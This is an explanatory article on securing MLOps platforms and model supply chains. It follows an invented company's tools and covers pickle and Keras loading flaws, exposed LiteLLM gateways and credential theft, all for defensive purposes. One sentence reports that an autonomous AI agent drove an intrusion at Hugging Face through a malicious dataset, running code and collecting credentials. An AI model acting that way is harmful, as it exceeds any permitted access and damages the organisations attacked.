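# Securing machine-learning operations platforms and their software supply chains

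## What MLOps platforms do and how their vulnerabilities are described

Machine-learning operations (MLOps) is the practice of building and maintaining machine-learning models through automated, repeatable steps. An MLOps platform is the software that automates those steps. It trains models, tracks how each version was made, stores the versions, deploys them, and serves them to the programs that use their outputs. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to 2015 and cites a definition that likens MLOps to an assembly line.

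MLOps grew out of DevOps, in which the people who write software and the people who run it share one automated process for testing and releasing it. Models also need retraining, because their predictions can become less accurate within months. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes MLOps as DevOps extended by continuous training. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), by JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and checking software, compares retraining a model every night because the data has changed to rebuilding a program every night because the source code has changed.

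To do this work, a platform has to run code that its users write and hold credentials for the places where the company keeps its data. Both matter to an attacker, and the easiest way to see why is to follow one model from start to finish.

### One model's path through a small company

Brackwater is an invented grocery delivery company of forty people, but the tools they use are real. Dana, its data scientist, wants a model that predicts how late each van will arrive. Owen, its only platform engineer, looks after the servers.

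Dana begins in JupyterLab, a web application in which she writes short blocks of code, runs them one at a time and sees each result under its block. The document that holds the code, her notes and the results is called a notebook. Her browser displays the notebook, but the code runs on a Jupyter server, which may be a far larger machine than her laptop. The server also stores her notebooks and working files, including extracts of Brackwater's delivery records and sometimes a database password that she has carelessly typed into a block of code. Jupyter's maintainers write, "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution." Anyone who gets in can start a kernel, the process that executes a notebook's code, or open a terminal and type commands. By default, the server requires a secret token for access but doesn't restrict what users can do once they are in.

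Once the experiment works, Dana rewrites it as a training pipeline, a fixed series of steps that can run without her. Brackwater uses Kubeflow for this. Kubeflow runs on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across a group of machines. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and partly isolated from the machine it runs on. Dana's pipeline fetches the previous day's deliveries, cleans them, trains a model and tests it. Kubeflow's *Overview* defines a pipeline as a loop-free graph of such steps, in which each step runs as one container and the user supplies the logic inside. So anyone with permission to submit a pipeline can, by design, run their own program on Brackwater's machines.

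Kubeflow keeps its files in an object store, a service such as Amazon S3 that stores files by name. According to Kubeflow's *Object Store Configuration*, the store holds pipeline definitions and each step's input and output files. Kubeflow needs credentials to access the store, which may be a long-lived access key or, on some clouds, a role that the provider grants to Kubeflow. Anyone with a copy of the access key can use it, whereas the role requires no permanent key.

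Brackwater stores each night's model in an MLflow model registry, from which its staff and servers fetch model versions. The registry numbers the versions, links each to the training run that produced it, and accepts tags such as "passed checks". It also supports aliases, which are names that can be moved from one version to another. Owen gives the alias "champion" to version 7, and a short script on the serving side looks up the champion and fetches its files. According to MLflow's documentation, reassigning the alias is enough to change which model answers production traffic. Anyone with permission to move the alias can therefore change what customers see.

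JFrog describes a fully automatic pipeline that deploys a new model as soon as it passes its evaluation. Brackwater puts a person between evaluation and deployment. Patel and colleagues describe such a gate as a mix of automated tests and manual review, and at Brackwater it consists of Owen reading the test results before he moves the alias.

MLflow's *Architecture Overview* describes two stores behind the registry. One is a database of facts about models and training runs, and the other is an artifact store for large files, mainly the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. A team reaches both through a tracking server. The registry has little need to run Dana's models itself, but some of the files it distributes can run code when somebody loads them. MLflow's own example of an artifact is a model saved in pickle, a Python format that carries this risk.

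Model serving means running a model on a server that answers requests over a network, rather than embedding it in an application. Brackwater serves its model with KServe. Before the model server starts, a helper program downloads the model from the location given in the configuration. KServe's documentation lists cloud storage, Git repositories, ordinary web addresses and Hugging Face, the public site where people share models and datasets. KServe needs credentials for private locations. It can also run the company's own code before, during and after each prediction, as KServe's *Python Runtime SDK* shows. Brackwater uses this to turn a street address into coordinates before the prediction and to round the answer to whole minutes afterwards.

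Brackwater's customer-service desk also uses large language models from outside companies to draft replies. Its requests go through LiteLLM, an AI gateway, which is a server that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys to all of them. LiteLLM offers one address for more than a hundred providers. Owen gives each application a virtual key with its own list of models, budget and rate limit, so the applications never see the providers' real keys. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* identifies the master key as the administrator's key, which can create other keys.

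LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in the gateway's database but leaves request logs and cached answers in plain text. A thief with a copy of the database could therefore read customers' messages immediately, but would need the encryption key to use the provider keys. The gateway needs that encryption key to work, so an intruder who can run code on the gateway can get both the messages and the provider keys. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* lets Owen, the gateway's owner, run code there by writing a Python function that inspects, alters or blocks each request and response.

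Brackwater monitors the model by comparing predicted with actual arrival times. When the error grows, Dana changes the pipeline, and the next version goes through the same steps.

### Vulnerabilities and their labels

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means they can read, change or stop something they should not be able to.

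A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier for one such vulnerability, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Each CVE has a record that describes the problem and the affected product. Organisations authorised by the CVE program assign the numbers, and many of them make the software in question. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) for software makers, together with US and foreign partner agencies. The guide uses "vulnerability" for the weakness itself and "CVE" for the identifier and record of a weakness that has become public. A tool may have no CVEs simply because nobody has examined it.

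Some other dangers never get a CVE because they come from how a format or feature is meant to work. JFrog calls these inherent vulnerabilities and separates them from implementation vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in one product's code or defaults that a patch can fix. A bug that let strangers skip Jupyter's token would be an implementation vulnerability, and Owen could expect a CVE and an update. But Jupyter is designed to run whatever a logged-in user types. That vulnerability is inherent, so no update will remove it, and Owen has to learn about it from somewhere other than a list of CVEs.

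The most serious label in common use is remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own program on someone else's machine over a network. Dana also runs her own programs on other machines over a network as part of her ordinary work on an MLOps platform, but she has Brackwater's permission. Login and permissions matter so much on these systems because they separate authorized users like her from attackers.

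The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. The score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much the attacker can then read or damage. The published score usually describes the flaw in general and leaves out the circumstances of any one company. For example, a flaw that lets anybody who can connect to a tracking server run code on it would score near the top of the scale, but if Owen's server accepts connections from only two machines, he may have a day or two to spare. A flaw with a middling score that reveals a single file would be more urgent if that file held the gateway's master key.

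CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CVSS, by contrast, estimates how severe a flaw could be. A flaw's absence from the catalog does not show that nobody has exploited it, because attacks may have gone unnoticed, and fewer people are watching for them in specialised software with few users.

Each score also covers a single flaw, whereas intruders tend to use an attack chain, a sequence of steps in which each gives the access that the next one needs. At Brackwater, an outsider might use a modest flaw to read files on the notebook server and find a key to the object store in one of them. If the key allows its holder to overwrite files there, the outsider can replace the champion model with a doctored one, and the serving machine will run the attacker's code when it loads the file. No step needs a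 flaw with a critical score. Owen can break the chain at any step, for example by giving the notebook server a key that can read the object store but cannot write to it.

### Zero-days, known flaws and disputes

People use "zero-day" loosely for almost any alarming new flaw, so the term covers situations in which Owen would have to do quite different things.

Strictly speaking, a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when an attacker finds or uses it. With no update to install, Owen can switch off the affected feature, disconnect the server from the network, or monitor it closely while he waits for a fix.

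A privately reported flaw also lacks a fix at first, but the researcher who finds it tells the maintainers and not the public. They agree to keep the flaw secret for a period, called an embargo, while the maintainers write and test a fix. If all goes well, Owen hears of the flaw on the day he can install the fix. CISA cautions that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, because a malicious party may discover the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. If either happens before the fix is ready, the flaw becomes a zero-day.

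A known flaw is a vulnerability that has been published and usually fixed, but is still present wherever nobody has updated the software. Once a fix is available, operators still have to install it, and their time is limited because the announcement and the repaired code show attackers where to look. Maintainers can make this harder by fixing a flaw without mentioning it. CISA's guide advises against these silent fixes and cites a warning that they spread far less widely than fixes with a clear description.

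Lastly, the maintainers may deny that there is a flaw. For example, a researcher may find that a training server, as installed, runs jobs for anyone who connects, and report this as a missing login. The maintainers may reply that their manual tells users to put the server on a trusted network. The CVE Program's rules tend to favour the researcher because they recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. However, they also state that these judgements are disputed more often than others, and they allow exceptions for defaults that are well documented and widely known. Under the program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, each side must give its reasons, and a record may be published with the tag "disputed". The tag may be temporary or stay indefinitely, as members of the program's board discuss in its podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. A disputed record differs from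 a rejected one, which should no longer be relied on.

The dispute over the word is secondary for Owen. If the server accepts jobs from strangers, it will keep doing so however the dispute is settled, and a patch may never come. He will have to add a login or restrict network access himself.

### The software supply chain, with models in it

So far the weak points have been in tools that Brackwater installed, but other people wrote those tools and relied on still others' work. A software supply chain is everything and everyone that contributes to the software an organisation runs: the outside packages, the packages that those packages need, the maintainers and their accounts, the machines that build each release, and the sites that distribute it. When Owen installs LiteLLM, he also installs many smaller packages that he did not choose individually. An attacker who gains control of any of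 them may reach Brackwater without finding a mistake in Brackwater's own set-up.

CVEs cover malicious code unevenly. The CVE Program's rules forbid treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, because it works as its author intended. If someone has tampered with a legitimate product to make it malicious, the rules allow a CVE to be assigned but do not require it. A scanner that only looks for CVEs may therefore miss a malicious package.

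Machine learning adds suppliers to the software supply chain. Suppose Dana wants a second model, one that sorts customers' emails by subject. She has neither the data nor the money to train a language model from scratch, so she downloads one from Hugging Face. She then adds an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that fits a general model to a particular task, which she may well download too. KServe's *Multiple Storage URIs* gives a configuration that fetches a base model and its adapters from separate places. The customer-service desk sees a single model, but it can have two suppliers, in addition to whoever assembled the datasets used to train each part.

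Model-loading code also belongs on the list. To use a model file, a program must read it and rebuild the model in memory. That program may come from a well-known library or from the stranger who uploaded the weights. JFrog points out that many model formats and a few dataset libraries allow code to run during loading, so a download that looks like data can contain executable code.

Even a file that runs no code can do harm. If a pipeline makes nightly predictions from delivery records, someone who alters the records can change the next night's predictions without touching the pipeline's code. A user could in principle read an ordinary package's source code before installing it, but reading a model's several billion weights would tell them nothing. They have to judge the model by where it came from, how it behaves in tests, and what the program that loads it can do.

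## Listing what is exposed: features, accounts and secrets

Owen's first task is to list Brackwater's attack surface, which is every point where somebody could get into the platform or misuse it once inside. Any company that runs software needs such a list, but the list for an MLOps platform is longer.

Notebooks, pipelines and model servers are built to run users' code, so an attacker may need only a login to run their own. On most other servers, they would first have to find a mistake. Owen lets Dana read nearly all the records because she cannot know in advance which ones will help to predict a late van, so an intruder with her login could read them too. The servers also hold credentials for databases, storage and outside providers, and an intruder on one server may get all of them. The tools were still new in 2024, when JFrog estimated that the oldest open-source MLOps platforms had existed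 for about five years. JFrog also said that AI experts are usually not security experts.

### Features that run code

JFrog's 2024 research is a useful model for the inventory because it examined platforms feature by feature. The researchers chose six of the most popular open-source platforms and worked out how an attacker could abuse each feature once a company had installed the platform on an internal network. They found more than 20 CVEs across several makers' products. The individual findings are now dated because maintainers have had two years to change the software, but the research's division of vulnerabilities into inherent and implementation ones is still useful.

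JFrog explains the division with an imaginary Python package containing a function that unpickles whatever it receives, as its name makes plain. Anyone who passes it a hostile file will run hostile code, yet most people would not assign it a CVE, because Python's documentation already warns about pickle and in most cases nobody could fix such a function without making it useless. Python programmers have had years to learn about this danger, but users of newer machine-learning formats have had less time to learn which ones carry a similar risk.

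The boundary between the two kinds can change, though. When JFrog began its research, Hugging Face's library for loading datasets by default ran a script that came with the data, which JFrog classed as inherent. Version 2.20.0, released in mid-2024, runs such a script only if the user explicitly allows it. A later release may change what a feature does by default, so Owen should write down the version and date beside each entry.

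A less obvious feature of this kind is that the output of a block of code in Jupyter can include JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Dana's browser runs it with the same rights as the Jupyter page itself, which can run Python on the server. A bug that lets an attacker insert a script into a page is often a moderate problem on an ordinary website, but in Jupyter it can give the attacker control of the notebook server. JFrog found a bug like this in MLflow's client library that a settings file from an untrusted source could trigger. The company also released a Jupyter extension that isolates such output. Owen's entry for notebooks has to cover their output as well as the code Dana types.

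Many of the implementation vulnerabilities resulted from a missing login. In the default configurations of Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, anyone who could connect to the platform could run code on it through the pipeline feature. The makers expected customers to keep the platform on a trusted network or put their own login in front of it. JFrog thought few customers would do either, and attackers had by then exploited a similar weakness on thousands of servers running Ray, another platform. Owen should record who can actually connect to each feature, which may be many more people than he expected when he installed it.

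Two products with the same feature can also differ in how much an intruder gains from it. JFrog's researchers ran code on both KServe and Seldon Core by uploading a malicious model. On KServe, the code ran in a separate container and could not reach other models, although a flaw in the underlying Linux system could still have let it escape. Seldon Core kept all its models in one container, so one malicious model could alter or copy the others.

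JFrog's first recommendation is to switch off whatever nobody needs. Owen finds a second notebook server, left over from a trial, and deletes it.

### Whether a long list of CVEs means an unsafe tool

Owen might try to save time by starting with the tools that have the most CVEs. In its 2024 research, JFrog counted 38 critical and high-severity CVEs in MLflow over two years, and far fewer in Jenkins, a long-established server that builds and tests software automatically. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) put the number of critical ones at 15 for MLflow and two for Jenkins. JFrog took the difference as evidence that MLOps tools are immature.

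A tool can have many CVEs because it has many flaws or because many people are searching it for flaws. stack.watch's *Lfprojects Mlflow*, an early-2024 tally of published vulnerabilities, shows none from 2018 to 2021, one in 2022 and 19 in 2023. The increase probably reflects researchers turning their attention to MLflow more than a sudden decline in its security.

Jenkins's later vulnerability counts make the 2024 comparison look even weaker. stack.watch's *Jenkins Continuous Integration Engine* lists 7 vulnerabilities for 2024, 75 for 2025 and 118 for 2026 up to early September. Part of the increase may come from a change in counting, because many of the recent entries concern plugins, optional additions often written by third parties. But on 2 September 2026 alone, the list gained 13 flaws in Jenkins itself and Stapler, the web framework it uses, which is nearly twice the total for all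 of 2024.

Jenkins was already a mature product in those two years, but people had more reason to examine it and better tools for doing so. According to Jenkins' *Reporting Security Vulnerabilities*, the project scheduled a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, from November 2025 to November 2026. A Jenkins (2026) security advisory names the European Commission as the bounty's sponsor. The bounty started too late to explain most of the 2025 figure, but it probably contributed to the 2026 one. AI models have also become good at finding flaws. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three times the previous monthly record.

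*lfprojects mlflow Vulnerabilities*, a page last updated after mid-August 2026, lists 78 CVEs for MLflow since 2022. By raw count, Jenkins and its plugins gained more entries in eight months than MLflow did in over four years. Neither total is exact because, according to stack.watch, some vulnerabilities may be listed under a different product name.

The counts reflect real flaws as well as how hard people have looked for them. MLflow's flaws have been serious, with an average CVSS score of 8.0, compared with 5.8 for the 2026 Jenkins entries. The 2023 records also show the same mistake in March, April, May and December: a user could request a file outside the folder that MLflow was supposed to share. This repetition suggests a real weakness in how the developers checked requests. CISA added one MLflow flaw to the KEV catalog on 19 August 2026, so attackers have exploited at least one.

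CVE counts also leave out most of the security problems developers discuss. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security-related discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. Only 320 of them, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because a trained classifier picked out most of the discussions, and about 13% of its picks were wrong in a sample the researchers checked. Their definition of a security issue also included crashes caused by incompatible software, which were the most common complaint. Still, among deployment problems, they most often found insecure default settings and user mistakes, and many problems like these never receive a CVE.

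Owen can use the CVE history to estimate how often he will have to install updates, but not to tell which of his servers is most exposed, because that depends largely on his settings and on who has an account.

### Stolen accounts on managed platforms

Brackwater runs its own servers. It could instead rent a managed platform, where a cloud provider runs the machines and installs the updates. Owen would have less patching to do, but an attacker with Dana's credentials could still access the models and data.

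In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's X-Force Red, a team that attacks clients' systems with permission, examined Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. Once an attacker has a valid credential, their attacks on all three need no software flaw in the platform.

In Hawkins and Thompson's Azure example, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a sign-in the attacker started. This gives the attacker an access token, a temporary pass, which they use to download the company's models through the normal interface. In the BigML example, someone has left an access key to the company's private datasets in a public code repository. In the Vertex AI example, the attacker is already inside the office network and copies a token that Google's command-line tool saved on an engineer's computer. In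 each case, the platform is working as its makers intended. The researchers also found few public rules for detecting this kind of misuse, so a company could not count on its existing alarms to catch it.

Hawkins's later article, *Becoming the trainer*, extended the work to Amazon's SageMaker and to MLflow. Hawkins and other members of the team had carried out these attacks in exercises for clients. The article does not give the number of clients or failed attempts, so it cannot show how common such weaknesses are or how often criminals use them.

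Owen can use Hawkins's examples to decide where to look for secrets. In one, a data scientist had left the MLflow password in plain text in a notebook. On the rented machines that ran training jobs, the team frequently found credentials in environment variables, which are settings a computer passes to the programs it starts. These credentials often gave access to an MLflow server or the company's main data stores. Storing passwords in a secrets manager, a service that releases them only to approved users and programs, would have kept the MLflow password out of the notebook.

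Hawkins also lists the permissions an attacker needs, which are fewer than Owen might expect. An attacker can copy a model from SageMaker with read-only access to SageMaker and to the storage that holds the model files. Replacing the model with a doctored one requires write access to the storage, but still only read access to SageMaker. A company could therefore guard its model registry carefully and still leave its models open to tampering because too many people can overwrite the underlying files. Brackwater also keeps its model files in an object store behind MLflow, so Owen has to list permissions for both.

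In another exercise, the attackers got into the company by phishing and found an access token for its code repository in an ordinary shared folder. They used the token to change a training script, which the training environment then fetched and ran. An expiry date on the token might have prevented this, as might a rule requiring a second person to approve every change.

Hawkins concludes that companies should protect the people who train models as they would a database administrator, with two-factor authentication, closer monitoring of their computers and, if possible, a separate account used only for training systems. At Brackwater, Dana's account can read more of the company's data than Owen's, although people had always thought of Owen's as the dangerous one.

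### Gateways with the example key still in place

Sometimes an attacker does not have to steal a credential, because the owner never set one. Wiz, a cloud security company, searched for LiteLLM gateways open to the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 gateways (9.6%) accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's instructions or required no login.

The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 191 of the 294 gateways that accepted the example key had no key set, so any value would have worked. The other 103 still used the example key. In versions before 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a master key gave every visitor administrator rights. In September 2026, the setup guide still printed the example key above an instruction to replace it before real use. LiteLLM's security policy excludes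 attacks that depend on this kind of mistake, and the missing login has no CVE.

Wiz drew its sample in February 2026 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and published the results in September. The sample excludes gateways reachable only from a company's own network. Owners who leave a gateway open to the whole internet may also be less careful about keys, so the rate among all LiteLLM users may be lower. The scan also does not show how many of the 294 gateways held working provider keys or how many had already been breached.

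There is no reliable newer figure. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be test systems or honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to watch attackers. Some of the February gateways may also have been decoys.

Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests from 73 internet addresses to the administration functions of decoy gateways. Some of the senders were attackers guessing the example key and other obvious placeholders.

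Anyone who guesses the master key can in practice run code on the server, because LiteLLM lets an administrator start programs there. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a deliberate design choice that the year's patches have not changed. Shriki adds that a gateway can connect to internal tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to other software. In Wiz's tests, an administrator could also use the gateway to obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real company.

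Owen can set a long random master key without upgrading anything, which blocks every attack route in Wiz's research that requires the old one. He should then treat the new key as one of the most valuable secrets in the company. He also needs to remember that secrets exist in the memory of running programs as well as in files. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attackers trying to extract credentials from AI systems while they were running.

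### Brackwater's inventory

Owen gives each feature its own row. To find out who can reach it, he borrows a laptop with no special permissions and checks what he can open from the office network, rather than relying on his network diagram. To his surprise, the model registry opens immediately.

He then searches notebooks, configuration files and environment variables for secrets, and notes what each one allows its holder to do. He finds that the notebook server's key to the object store allows writing, although he had thought it allowed only reading. He records where each secret is kept but never copies the secret itself, because a list containing the secrets would be a valuable target for an attacker.

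The last column takes longest to fill in because he has to trace each secret to everything it gives access to. He adds the code repository and the two laptops after reading about IBM's exercises, and leaves outside packages and downloaded models for a separate list. The table shows what he finds, with only the gateway's master key fixed so far.

| Feature | Who can reach it | What it runs | Which secrets it holds | What it can reach |
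|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks (JupyterLab) | Dana, Owen and a former contractor whose token still works | Whatever a logged-in user types, plus scripts in displayed output | Object-store key with write access; database password in an old notebook | Delivery records, object store, MLflow, the internet |
| Training pipeline (Kubeflow) | Dana and Owen directly; anyone who can change the pipeline code | Any container named in a submitted pipeline | Object-store key; database password in an environment variable | Delivery database, object store, MLflow |
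| Pipeline code (Git repository) | Dana, Owen and two web developers | Nothing itself, but Kubeflow runs its contents every night | An old access token in a deleted file that is still in the history | Everything the pipeline can reach |
| Object store | Anyone with a valid key | Nothing | No passwords, but all model files and extracts of delivery records | The model server, which loads files from it |
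| Model registry (MLflow) | Everyone on the office network | Very little, but some files it distributes can run code when loaded | Its database password; object-store key with write access | Its database, object store, and the model server through the "champion" alias |
| Model serving (KServe) | The delivery app for predictions; Owen for configuration | Any code in the model file; Brackwater's own code for addresses and rounding | Read-only object-store key | Object store, address-lookup service |
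| AI gateway (LiteLLM) | The customer-service app with a virtual key; Owen with the master key | Owen's checks on requests; any program an administrator starts | Master key, encryption key and all provider keys; customers' messages in its logs | Model providers, its database, Brackwater's cloud account |
| Dana's and Owen's laptops | Their owners, and anyone who tricks them into opening a hostile file | Any program they install | Saved cloud tokens and logged-in browser sessions; the master key in Owen's password manager | Every other row |

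## Deciding which models and datasets may be loaded

Owen's inventory lists the tools Brackwater runs, but not the outside files those tools open. Dana wants to download a language model from Hugging Face to sort customers' emails, along with an adapter by a different uploader. Files in some model formats can run code when they are loaded, with the same access as the person or server loading them. On Dana's notebook server, that access includes the delivery records and a key that can overwrite every model in the object store, so a malicious file loaded there could spread to the serving machine.

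### How loading a model can run a program

In memory, a model is a Python object made up of large arrays of numbers and the smaller objects that organize them. Saving the model converts that object into bytes, and loading it rebuilds the object from those bytes. Python's built-in module for doing both is pickle, which can handle almost any object. PyTorch, the main library for developing neural networks, uses pickle.

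A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how Python carries them out:

1. Simple instructions create numbers, text and lists and put them on a stack, which is a pile of intermediate results.
2. An import instruction gives the name of a Python function or class. Python finds it among the installed packages and puts it on the stack.
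3. A call instruction runs that function with arguments from the stack and puts the result back.
4. When the instructions end, Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the finished model.

Pickle needs the function calls because copying values is not enough to rebuild every object. For example, if a model keeps its weights in a separate file, the programmer can attach a function that reads them. Pickle saves the names of the function and the file, and Python calls the function when somebody loads the model.

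Pickle itself doesn't limit which function a file can name. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands instead of the one that reads weights, and Python will call it. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so Dana might not notice anything wrong.

Pickle's ability to call functions during loading is what JFrog calls an inherent vulnerability, because a patch that removed function calls would also stop many legitimate models from loading. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but the format is still common. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model and 21% offered models only as pickle. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

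Makers of large language models have mostly moved to safer formats. But people who adapt those models sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings, so Dana's adapter could come with one even if its weights are in a safe format.

### Code in Keras files, model repositories and datasets

Keras, another library for building neural networks, lets a model include a Lambda layer, which wraps the author's own Python code. Keras's older H5 format stores that code inside the model file, and loading the file can run it. JFrog demonstrated this with an H5 model that opened the calculator on the computer of anyone who loaded it. The newer .keras format describes the model in JSON, a plain-text data format, and has a setting called safe_mode, on by default, that is supposed to block code in Lambda layers.

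An uploader who has designed an unusual model may publish Python files that define it alongside the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs those files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Turning it on amounts to installing a program written by the uploader, so the user should review the code as they would any other outside program.

Datasets can contain loading code too. Before version 2.20.0, Hugging Face's Datasets library by default ran a Python file with the same name as the repository. Two lines of Dana's code that seemed only to fetch data could therefore run a stranger's script. Version 4.0.0 removed loading scripts, according to the release notes on NewReleases.

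That change also broke datasets that relied on a script. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a reply suggests either using a copy of the dataset that needs no script or downgrading to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Owen should choose the copy, because downgrading would make loading scripts possible again for every dataset on that machine.

An intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the dataset used two methods to run code on a machine that processed uploads. One was a loader that accepted remote code, and the other was a template injection, in which software executes text that it should only have inserted into a document or setting. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Elastic, an autonomous AI agent drove the intrusion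 and used the dataset to read files on the machine before running code there. Brackwater therefore has to treat datasets as cautiously as models and process new datasets on a machine with no valuable credentials.

### Testing the settings advertised as safe

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team can avoid these problems by choosing a loader with a setting that appears safe. It first compared the documentation of five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five sites that distribute models. Of the sites, only Hugging Face documented active scanning. PyTorch Hub ran the loading code of whichever public repository the user named, with no automated check.

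The researchers then concentrated on Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, and on Keras with safe_mode on. Both were presented as secure while still restoring a complete model from one file. The researchers read the source code of both by hand and found three previously unknown flaws in each. All six allowed a model file to run code of the attacker's choice during loading. The researchers call the flaws zero-days, although they told the maintainers before publishing.

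Both products store the model's structure as JSON, which holds only data, but their JSON can name Python classes and functions for the library to find and use, so it behaves much like pickle. In the first Keras flaw, the library barely checked which functions a file could name. Keras then restricted the names mostly to its own modules, but the researchers found functions inside Keras that could switch safe_mode off. They also found that Keras ignored safe_mode for old H5 files without warning the user.

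The Skops flaws had a similar cause. In two of them, Skops checked one part of a description but used another part to decide what to run. In the third, a function for writing a model's documentation page silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not a real Skops archive. Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 contain the last of the fixes, so Owen should treat older versions as unsafe for outside models.

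Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe_mode as a security boundary. It added, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." Keras's maintainers still fixed the H5 problem when the researchers reported it to them.

In the study's survey, 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models rated short pieces of code, two of which were identical except for safe_mode. When the setting was on, the number of people who worried that the model might run arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the figures may not hold for practitioners in general. But each person saw both versions, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Brackwater's rule should therefore not allow "safe mode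 was on" as a reason to admit a model.

The paper advises against relying on file formats for security, but it closely examined only two products, both of which try to restore complete models, and left out safetensors, which stores only weights. It argues that a more expressive format gives an attacker more to work with. By that reasoning, a format that can express almost nothing, such as safetensors, should be much safer.

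### The Transformers flaw of 2026

The trust_remote_code setting has also failed. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that let a model run code on a user's machine even when the setting was off.

The flaw involved kernels, compiled routines that make a model run faster. Transformers can download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages. A model's configuration file could name any kernel repository in an internal option that uploaders were never supposed to control. Transformers then downloaded the package and ran its code without checking trust_remote_code. Inspecting the weights file would not have revealed the attack, because the weights could be harmless.

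An attack could work only if the victim had a version of Transformers from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, had the optional kernels package installed, and loaded the attacker's model. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. That version ignores the internal option in downloaded configuration files and requires trust_remote_code for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is narrower because Pluto traces the flaw to a change in 4.56.0, but Owen should install 5.3.0 or later in either case.

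Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in the six months before the fix. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million in the same period. Neither figure counts machines, because automated systems download the same package many times, but the smaller one better indicates how many people were exposed. Pluto argues that the exposed machines were especially valuable because people install kernels on powerful servers that often hold cloud credentials and training data.

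Many users also had little chance to learn they needed the update. Pluto reported the flaw on 23 February, and Hugging Face fixed it within ten days. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a list of kernel fixes but gave no severity or CVE. The CVE appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix, so a company that updated only in response to CVEs would have stayed exposed at least until then. Nearly three months after the release, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

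Transformers had another flaw of this kind in version 5.2.0. GitLab's June advisory, *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), describes how a setting in a downloaded LightGlue model, which matches points between two images, could override the user's decision to keep trust_remote_code off. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a similar flaw in PyTorch, with a CVSS score of 9.8. A model file could run code despite weights_only, the setting that restricts what a pickle file can do.

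Pluto concludes that companies should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. The settings are still worth using because they stop simple attacks, but Owen can't rely on them alone. If he first loads an outside model on a machine with no credentials and no outgoing network connection, a flaw like CVE-2026-4372 can expose little. Without that connection, Transformers also couldn't have fetched the malicious kernel.

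### Formats that store only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file stores a model's weights and has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Independent auditors have reviewed the format. According to Kellas and colleagues, GGUF, a format for running large language models efficiently, also has no known dangerous operations. An implementation bug in the software that reads these files could still let an attacker in, but a patch could fix it.

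The main drawback is that weights alone are not a complete model, because code has to define how they fit together. Transformers already contains that code for common designs, but an unusual model may need code from its uploader, so the user must again decide whether to enable trust_remote_code. Digregorio and colleagues make the same point about every format that saves only weights.

A repository can also offer both safetensors and pickle versions of a model. In the Kellas study, repositories with both had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Owen can't approve such a repository just because it contains a safetensors file, since a program might load the pickle version. He should copy only the safetensors file and the configuration into Brackwater's own storage.

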